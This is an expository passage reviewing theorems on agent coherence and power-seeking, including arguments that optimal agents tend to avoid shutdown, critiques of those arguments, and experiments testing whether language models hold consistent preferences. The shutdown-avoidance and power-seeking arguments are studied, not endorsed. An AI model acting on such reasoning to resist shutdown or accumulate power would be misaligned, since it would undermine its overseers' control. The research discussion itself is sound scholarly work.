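For agents with distant goals, this answers the charge that utility representations are empty, but it doesn't show that any particular agent has such goals. The theorem also allows for small errors. If a policy is nearly optimal, a conflict between two states shows that their values are close. But the proof fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in. The theorem also places no limit on which final states the agent prefers, so a robot that always ends up switched off, wherever it starts, counts as coherent.

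### Counting rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), gives a reason to think such robots are unusual. Suppose a robot can switch itself off permanently or enter room A, where it can stay or go on to room B and remain there. At every step it gets a reward that depends on whether it is off, in A or in B, and each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before. We can assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three states in six ways.

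| Off | Room A | Room B | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay in room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Go on to room B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay in room A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Go on to room B |

Staying on is best in four of the six. With more rooms to choose from, switching off would be best even less often.

The result in the fourth row depends on how patient the robot is. If γ is the discount rate, here 0.9, going through room A to room B is worth as much as a constant reward of (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × 3. This exceeds the reward of 2 for switching off only when γ is above a half. With γ below a half, the robot would switch off, and the count would be three against three.

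Turner and colleagues' theorem covers both cases. Suppose we can relabel states so that everything the agent could do after one action matches something it could do after another, and the agent can reach those states only through these two actions. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the action that leaves more options as favour the other. In the example, staying off forever matches staying in room A forever, while going on to room B is an extra option.

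They define the power of a state as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. Over the six assignments, being off has a power of 2, the average reward for that state. Room A has a power of 2⅔, because the agent can choose the better of two rooms.

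Turner and colleagues show that an action can lead to more power without being more likely to be optimal, so their definition of power does not make the conclusion true automatically. In one of their environments, going north leads to a state with a power of ¾ and going north-east to one with a power of ⅔, yet going north is not more likely to be optimal. This is possible because power is an average over all the goals the agent might have, and the best action depends on which goal it has. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 thesis, extends the results on power to agents that are only nearly optimal.

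In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Turner also applied the argument to preference orderings that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Rearranging the outcomes in a ranking works just like rearranging rewards. Of the six strict rankings of off, room A and room B, four put a room first. So if all we know about what a patient agent wants is that its preferences over these three outcomes are coherent, we should bet two to one that it will stay on.

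The odds no longer favour staying on if utilities are assigned to whole histories. Suppose a history records the robot's location and each command its policy gives, and the policy still gives commands after the robot has switched off, though they have no effect. With two possible commands on the second step, two histories begin with switching off and two with entering room A. Of the 24 ways to assign four different utilities to these histories, 12 make switching off best and 12 make staying on best. If we stop recording commands once the robot is off, there are three histories and the odds return to two to one in favour of staying on.

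### Counting sheep

How we divide outcomes therefore matters here as much as it did for Maurice's holidays. Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave.

If Dreamland has three states and the robot's alternatives are still rooms A and B, there are 120 ways to assign rewards of 1 to 5. The highest reward is in Dreamland in 72 of them, so a patient robot now usually gives up its freedom. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues must either accept this result or say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same. If they accept it, he says, developers could solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. He sympathises with the second answer but points out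 that it abandons the counting argument, since the agent's behaviour no longer depends on how many states there are.

The objection shows that the count requires a list of states whose values could plausibly vary separately. We might be able to defend such a list by pointing out that rooms with different tools differ in ways that matter to many goals, while two ways of counting sheep usually don't. But that defence relies on knowledge of what agents are likely to want, which the theorem was meant to do without.

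Thorstad also objects that an agent maximises its own rewards, not rearrangements of them. If a robot's highest reward is for being off, it will switch off, however many rearrangements of its rewards would make it stay on. He suggests Turner and colleagues mean that we were lucky to get such a robot, because slightly different training could easily have given it other rewards. That is a claim about training, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training makes all rearrangements similarly likely. Developers who reward a robot for obeying its off switch are trying to make some rearrangements much more likely than others.

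Even if most agents avoid shutdown, they won't necessarily take control from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent could similarly find power useful but reject some ways of getting it.

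### Random goals and larger choices

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, also considers agents with random desires. He finds that they tend to favour keeping their options open. But according to Thorstad, Gallow doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower humanity. Disempowering humanity might remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent might also prefer to keep an option without trying to make it as secure as possible.

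In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the case for power-seeking without assuming a reward at every step. His agents maximise the expected utility of a final outcome. He draws their utilities at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function and gives complete indifference zero probability. An agent that finds two options equally good chooses between them at random. Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the coherence arguments for it.

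He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. Suppose one room offers an apple or a banana, and another offers an apple, a banana or a cherry. If the agent never values two fruits equally, it has a one in three chance of liking cherries best, and then it must choose the second room. Otherwise it finds the rooms equally good and tosses a coin. So it chooses the second room two times in three.

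An agent may also gain more power to get any of the outcomes it might want. Imagine a machine that dispenses three kinds of fruit. It gives the agent the fruit it asks for 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A better machine does so with chances of 80%, 10% and 10%. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three fruits will choose the better machine. If an agent's favourite fruit has a utility of 1, the next 0.5 and the last 0, the machines have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.85. The agent would therefore accept up to about a 17.6% chance of ending up with its least favourite fruit if it could otherwise use the better machine.

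Gallow objects that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful, such as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary, but they predict which risks agents will take. He also uses them to argue that random agents tend to value survival, since a living agent could get roughly the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. The prediction has content because Tarsney defines power by the lotteries available to the agent, regardless of which one it wants.

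The results weaken when we compare options by relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. In an example from Tarsney, the outcomes are fruits, and one path leads to a single lottery while the other leads to a choice between two lotteries.

| | Apple | Banana | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second path, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second path, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

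The first path offers one lottery. The second offers two, one of which is the first path's lottery with apples and bananas swapped. Yet agents are equally likely to choose either path. Those that prefer apples to bananas take the first, and those that prefer bananas take the second, as they would have without the extra lottery.

Many pairs of options have no ranking by power. Suppose an agent can have an apple for certain or toss a coin for a banana or a cherry. It takes the apple if apples are its favourite and the coin toss if they are its least favourite. If apples come second, the choice depends on whether the apple is closer in value to the best fruit or the worst. Whether the apple or the coin toss is the more likely choice therefore depends on the distribution of utilities. Tarsney proves more generally that no convergent instrumental goal, one useful for most final goals, can rank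 every pair of options.

He thinks the prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would have every possible lottery available, so no other position could offer it more. To predict the everyday choices of an agent with limited opportunities, we would still need to know what it wants.

### Success that requires knowledge

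Another group of theorems starts from what an agent can do and derives something about what it has learned. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved one for agents that keep succeeding when their environment changes. Levine explains the method using an agent that, like a doctor, chooses between two treatments when a hidden condition determines which will work.

Suppose drug A cures only patients with the condition, with probability p, and drug B cures only those without it, with probability q. Researchers vary the share α of patients who have the condition and tell the agent its value each time. An agent that maximises cures switches from B to A when αp = (1 − α)q. If it switches at α = 25%, then 0.25p = 0.75q, so it is choosing as if p were three times q. Researchers can use more experiments of this kind to infer the other probabilities and which variables affect which.

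If the agent always responds optimally, Richens and Everitt's method recovers the relevant causal structure and probabilities exactly in almost all of the settings they cover. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The method requires researchers to know the agent's utility function, and the agent's decision must not change the variables that determine its utility. A thermostat would fail the test because it would make a cold room colder if we connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater.

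*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals and keeps the environment fixed. The agent sees the whole state of the environment and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice of several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

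Suppose the agent's chance of achieving every goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Then we can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.068. The bound is similar, about 0.065, for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001.

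For example, suppose a lever releases an apple with an unknown probability. Before a robot pulls it ten times, we ask the robot to choose between two goals: getting at most r apples, or getting more than r. An optimal robot picks whichever is more likely. If it picks "more than 6" over "at most 6" but "at most 7" over "more than 7", the probability must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pulls, a switch at r = 70 would narrow the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

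Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. Even so, the average error in the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result doesn't apply to agents that only need to get the next step right. For example, a robot that has to release an apple immediately needs to know which lever is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even an optimal one, need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

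They contrast their theorem with Savage's, which doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, since it can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers how the environment behaves because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds in it. If we instead assume that the agent would nearly always succeed according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

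Here, "contains a world model" means only that someone could reconstruct the probabilities from the policy. The agent may not use them to plan. A table like program C's, with the right choice for every goal, would also satisfy the theorem.

### Extensions to chance and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is less than a half. The proof needs this limit because a robot that tossed a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and nobody could learn anything about the lever from its choices.

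Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. We can ask the robot to choose between getting an apple on several pulls in a row and getting none on a single pull. If it prefers the apples when it needs three in a row but not when it needs four, then p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴, and p is between about 0.68 and 0.72. For an agent that meets the conditions, the error from goals like these shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

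The result holds even if the agent can't tell any of its states apart. Cifuentes explains that wandering at random is optimal for these goals, because the robot has unlimited time and will eventually find the lever and pull it. It only has to know the lever's probability when it makes its first choice. He adds that the result might fail if delays were penalised, and that it does fail if goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the real state. So the proof depends on what counts as success as well as on how often the agent succeeds.

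*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project to train language models to simulate AI agents' environments, cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That claim is right if "world model" means information that someone could extract from the policy. The theorem gives less support for training a separate simulator, because an agent that meets the theorem's conditions already has that information. A simulator may still be a good way to produce such an agent.

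### What each theorem forbids

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth and Lorell's | The agent cares only about final states and is not indifferent between all of them | Conflicting choices that link all the final states |
| Turner and colleagues' | Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally | A majority of rearrangements that favour the action with fewer options |
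| Richens and colleagues' | The agent succeeds at many goals with several steps | A policy that carries no information about how its actions change the world |

Only Turner and colleagues' theorem bears directly on whether agents resist shutdown, and it doesn't rule out any behaviour by a particular agent. A robot that switches itself off at the first opportunity is coherent by Wentworth and Lorell's standard, and its behaviour is optimal for a third of the reward assignments in the example with two rooms. Richens and colleagues' theorem about knowledge assumes that an agent can get from every state to every other, so it doesn't apply when shutdown is irreversible, as it is in Turner and colleagues' argument about power.

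If somebody could switch the robot back on, the world-model theorem could apply, but it would still not predict that the robot would resist shutdown. A general agent in Richens and colleagues' sense takes its goal as an input. If the goal is to reach the off state, the agent has to pursue it as competently as any other goal. Its knowledge of the world would help it avoid shutdown or shut down safely, depending on which goal it was given.

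## Tests of consistent preferences in language models

We could stipulate what the robot cared about in the examples with rooms and fruit, but researchers have to offer a language model choices and see what it picks. If they fix the list of options beforehand, the model's answers may or may not fit a single ranking, as with the shopper's purchases.

### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes and presented them in pairs to 23 language models. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times, and swapped the order of the options because models often favour one letter.

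Since repeated answers can differ, they fitted a random-utility formula, in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a horse, a kayak and $10 have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of ½. The formula predicts that the horse beats the kayak 84% of the time, the kayak beats the $10 84% of the time, and the horse beats the $10 98% of the time. If the variances can differ, as Mazeika and colleagues allow, the first two figures don't determine the third, but it still can't fall below half.

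The answers could have failed this test because the sentence about the kayak stays the same whatever the alternative is. The 500 averages and 500 variances have to fit choices across 124,750 possible pairs. If the researchers had counted "a kayak when the alternative is a horse" as a separate outcome, any set of answers would have fitted.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The rate fell steeply as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The fitted utilities also predicted choices between pairs held out of the fitting more accurately as scores rose. The ranking is only approximate, because a single cycle rules out an exact one. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million groups of three, so a rate of 0.5% would mean about 100,000 cycles.

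Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They used separate lists of outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and list. Guessing would predict 50%. The result is useful because these lists lack easy comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid strike, where almost any system trained on human writing would choose the kayak.

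Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. In larger models, the formulas predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This is some evidence for realism about utilities. It shows that the activations contain information about utility, but not that the model uses that information to choose.

### Gambles, means and delays

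A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine a ranking of lotteries, so Mazeika and colleagues tested lotteries separately. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome, then compared that utility with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, as Jeffrey's theory requires.

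The test is stricter than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because a model could satisfy all of them and still fail it. The random-utility formula sets its scale by how often a model's answers vary, and the axioms don't require this scale to match the one that predicts choices between gambles. Passing the test is evidence that these two ways of measuring utility agree.

They also checked whether models value some states as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, two starting states led to two final states with different probabilities, and the researchers tested whether the utilities of the starting states followed from those of the final ones. The match was better in more capable models. It was much worse when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

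The models' choices about delayed money were also regular, but they followed a pattern that can make an agent reverse its plans. Offered $1,000 now or another sum in 1 to 60 months, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. For example, if a payment n months away keeps 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its value, an agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, which is worth about $982. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months, worth about $470, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth about $455. After a year, it would abandon its plan to wait the extra month and take the $1,000. The choices it makes on any one day fit a utility function, but they conflict with its choices on other days unless its tastes have changed.

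### What a forced choice hides

When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by answering "A" in both orders. Averaging over the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50% preference for each option, made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

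But a model with a preferential gap could answer in the same way. Researchers could tell the two apart by slightly improving one option, but raising the sum to $10,000 or lowering it to $1,000 changes it too much. They could raise it to $3,100 instead, though they would also have to rule out a model that was inattentive to small differences.

Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences are more complete. But an agent that is indifferent between every two outcomes has complete preferences and is never decisive. A model that must answer "A" or "B" might also pick decisively between options it would otherwise have declined to compare. The trend is therefore good evidence that larger models answer more consistently, but weak evidence about completeness.

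The forced choice matters most for Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted the utility of saving N lives from a country with the curve a ln N + b. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, one life from the favoured country is worth e^(d/a) lives from the other. Suppose, with purely illustrative values, that a is 0.1 and d is 0.23. With variances of ½, the model would choose the favoured country only 59% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal, yet the exchange rate would be ten to one. They also note that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

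### Rewording the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenge the practice of inferring a model's cultural values from its survey answers. They test whether the values stay the same when the presentation changes, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They find that the answers shift with the format and framing of the questions, and conclude that such surveys need systematic checks before anyone relies on them.

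Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept the same preferences when the questions were presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after pages of code. The utilities fitted to the answers from each version correlated strongly, while randomly generated utilities did not.

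The two findings are compatible because a correlation across outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and a new kayak can stay high even if many close comparisons flip. Survey questions about culture are often close comparisons. So we can be fairly confident that these models rank very different outcomes consistently, but much less confident about any narrow preference measured with only one wording.

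Some rewordings also raise the question of whether the outcome is still the same. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares models' stated preferences with those their choices reveal, includes a choice between saving 100 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving 300. It then rewords the certain option to test for the framing effect that Tversky and Kahneman found in people. Counting both wordings as one outcome is easy to defend here, because the same people live and die.

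### Goldstein's argument for cycles

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that cyclic preferences are built into language models. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and draws its answer from them. Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model's probabilities would reflect the meaning of the questions, so the model would answer questions about preferences as if it had spread its confidence over several rankings, which in his example run from best to worst.

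| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives its most probable answer will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, so someone could take its money with the penny trades.

He derives a sure loss on bets in a similar way. Suppose two events can't both happen, and the model's most probable answers are that the first is 30% likely, the second is 40% likely, and one or the other is 30% likely. This can happen if several less probable hypotheses give different probabilities for each event but the same probability for one or the other. The model will pay $30 for a bet that returns $100 if the first event happens and $40 for the same bet on the second, and will sell a $100 bet on "one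 or the other" for $30, so it loses $40 whatever happens.

Goldstein's claim that enough spread over rankings is sufficient for cycles is too strong. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for the ranking A > B > C, 0.3 for A > C > B and 0.3 for B > A > C. No ranking has a majority, but the model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, so there is no cycle. Cycles occur only if the rankings disagree in particular ways, and Goldstein accepts that it is hard to say how often they will. His figures are hypothetical, and he doesn't report any cycles from a real model.

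He expects the uncertainty to persist however large models become, because they learn to predict varied text. That is reasonable for a model trained only to predict text, but less so for one that developers have also trained to give particular answers. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more decisive.

Goldstein acknowledges that a model that can see its earlier answers in the same conversation can make later ones agree with them, much as Thornley's agent avoids losses by remembering what it has turned down. The argument therefore applies best to choices made in separate conversations. He suggests that people might control dangerous AI systems by exploiting their cyclic preferences, and that this would be easier if conversations were short. An agent that kept notes between conversations could presumably make its choices agree across them too.

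### Searching for cycles in newer models

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a transitivity score of 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models and the 70B version of Llama 3.1. The lowest score, 0.957, went to the 8B version of Qwen 3. Cycles among three options are therefore rare or absent in these models' choices.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied a harder standard. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. They used six sets of descriptions, from severe wrongs to mild ones, and each set had one description for each of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. They presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 rounds of answers per model. They recorded the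 probabilities that a model assigned to "1" and "2" instead of sampling its answers.

| Standard | All 60 sets | GPT-5.2's 12 sets | DeepSeek's 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, which each choice follows with at least 50% probability | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| One ranking, which each choice follows with at least 90% probability | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Some mixture of rankings | 13 | 5 | 5 |

Meeting the first standard 36 times out of 60 is strong evidence of order, although Wasson and colleagues describe the structure they found as partial and unstable. Seven options allow about 2.1 million patterns of choice between pairs, and only 5,040 of these match a ranking, so a model that answered at random would meet the standard about once in 416 attempts. Failing the second standard isn't evidence of incoherence, since someone with a consistent ranking may find it hard to choose between two neighbouring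 wrongs.

The third standard tests Goldstein's assumption. If a model always chooses A over B and B over C, no mixture of rankings can explain it choosing A over C only half the time. Of the 60 sets, 47 failed in this or a similar way. Of the 24 sets that fit no single ranking, at least 11 also fit no mixture. So newer models still produce cycles, but many of these cycles can't come from the mechanism Goldstein describes.

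Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

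Averaging can create a ranking even from two cycles:

| Judgement | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The preferences in the first column form a cycle, and those in the second form a cycle in the opposite direction, but the averages rank C above B and B above A. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders. This sensibly cancels a constant bias towards the letter "A", but it can hide cycles that a user would run into, because the user sees the options in only one order.

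Wasson and colleagues had to switch off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities, and a model that deliberates before answering may be more or less consistent. They also used human ratings to link each description to a moral principle. If a model reads a description differently from the human raters, the ranking of principles means little, but a cycle in its preferences among the seven fixed descriptions is still inconsistent.

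### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a mixture of rankings often explains a model's choices better than one ranking with noise. They gave seven open-weight models pairs from lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life.

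If random noise affects every item equally, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. Nearly every model broke this rule on nearly every list by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when the wording and order were fixed.

This refutes the simplest random-utility formulas but not Mazeika and colleagues' formula, which allows some utilities to be noisier than others. Suppose A's utility has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, while B's and C's have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The formula predicts that B beats C almost always but that A beats C only 58% of the time. Cycles in a model's majority choices are more damaging, because both kinds of formula exclude them. Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B, which usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete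 rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They then fitted up to five rankings to each model's answers and measured how many it effectively used. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed 4.9 for the moral dilemmas, close to the limit of five, where the method had become less reliable on artificial data. Extra rankings always make it easier to fit choices already observed, so Chawla and colleagues tested the mixtures on held-out pairs. In most cases the mixtures predicted these at least as well as a single ranking did.

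Chawla and colleagues call a language model a "parliament of thoughts", whose members hold different values. The city populations suggest that some of the results come from confusion about facts, not from different values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third of the 50 cities in two rankings that together had 41% of the weight, but 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that such confusion also produces multiple rankings, and that their method cannot distinguish a mixture from noise that affects several items together.

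### Budgets and dollar values

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT the kind of budget test that economists use on shoppers. GPT made 25 budget decisions in each of several areas, and the researchers checked them against GARP. They scored violations by the money wasted, using Afriat's index, on which 1 means no violations. Mazeika and colleagues cite the study as evidence that language models can act rationally in small, constrained tasks.

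A model can get a perfect score by following a very simple rule. If it always spends half its money on each of two goods, it satisfies GARP at any prices, because that split maximises the product of the two quantities. The test would show that the model follows the rule, and an economist could predict its next purchase, but the score would be poor evidence that the model had weighed one good against the other.

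Dollar judgements can be inconsistent even when the ranking they imply is consistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems that use a language model to turn people's descriptions of what they want into numbers. It tests whether one stable utility function measured in dollars could reproduce the average judgements, and concludes that it could not. If a model's judgements put an apple at $1 more than a banana and a banana at $1 more than a cherry, they should put the apple at $2 more than the cherry. A figure of $5 would fail this test but pass any test for cycles, because the ranking of the three fruits would be the same.

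*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* identifies another failure that tests on pairs cannot detect. The models it covers largely satisfy the other axioms it measures but violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, like the diner whose choice between steak and chicken depended on whether frog's legs were on the menu. Every menu in the study by Mazeika and colleagues had two options, so a model could have ranked all 500 outcomes with perfect consistency in pairs and still violated this axiom when offered three.

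### Offering a model what it prefers

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the forced choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of open questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. So the preferences a model shows in forced choices carry over to its other answers, but far from perfectly.

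Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences carry over to their work. They asked models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese to English. The prompt said that if the model's text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. A panel of other language models then compared the two texts without knowing which was which.

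| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort or not | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The second figure shows that the models could have done better and that the judges would have noticed if they had. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model's preferences motivate it elsewhere.

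They are right that the motivation needs separate evidence, but their experiment may underestimate it. A person who always chooses $101 over $100 wouldn't work noticeably harder for the extra dollar. Many of the outcomes were lives saved in one group or another, and a model could rank these consistently even if its preferences among them were weak. Models did do worse work when the outcome was harmful. The researchers had chosen these harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. So the consequences of a task can affect how well a model does it, at least when they are bad enough.

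Other kinds of behaviour fit the stated preferences better. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but that results for task performance were mixed or null. We might expect this if the forced choices mainly record what a model will endorse, since recommending a charity is also an endorsement and writing a better incident report is not.

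### Random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "coherence" in a sense that has little to do with the axioms. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they ask whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal. They run a model repeatedly on a task and split its error into bias, the part that stays the same across runs, and variance, the part that changes between runs. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance.

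Suppose two robots should stop at square 10. One always stops at square 13. Its squared error is 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other stops at square 7 or square 13 with equal probability. On average it stops at square 10, so its squared error of 9 is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. The effect of making models larger depended on the experiment, and they doubt that size alone will remove the problem. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. A robot that misses by 3 squares on average with a variance of 1 has an error-incoherence of 1/(3² + 1), or 10%. If training cuts the average miss to 0.1 and the variance to 0.09, the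 total error falls from 10 to 0.1, but error-incoherence rises to 90%.

Low randomness is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a utility function. A program that always makes the circular choices behind the penny trades gives the same answers on every run, yet no assignment of utilities to the three fruits fits its choices. The robot that stops sometimes at square 7 and sometimes at square 13 perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to any square exactly three away from the target and 0 to the rest.

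High variance doesn't rule out that a model's failures serve a goal, either. A model might settle on one of two wrong goals at the start of each run and then pursue it efficiently. Its errors could look as random across runs as the second robot's, but within any one run it would be as purposeful as a model that always had the same wrong goal.
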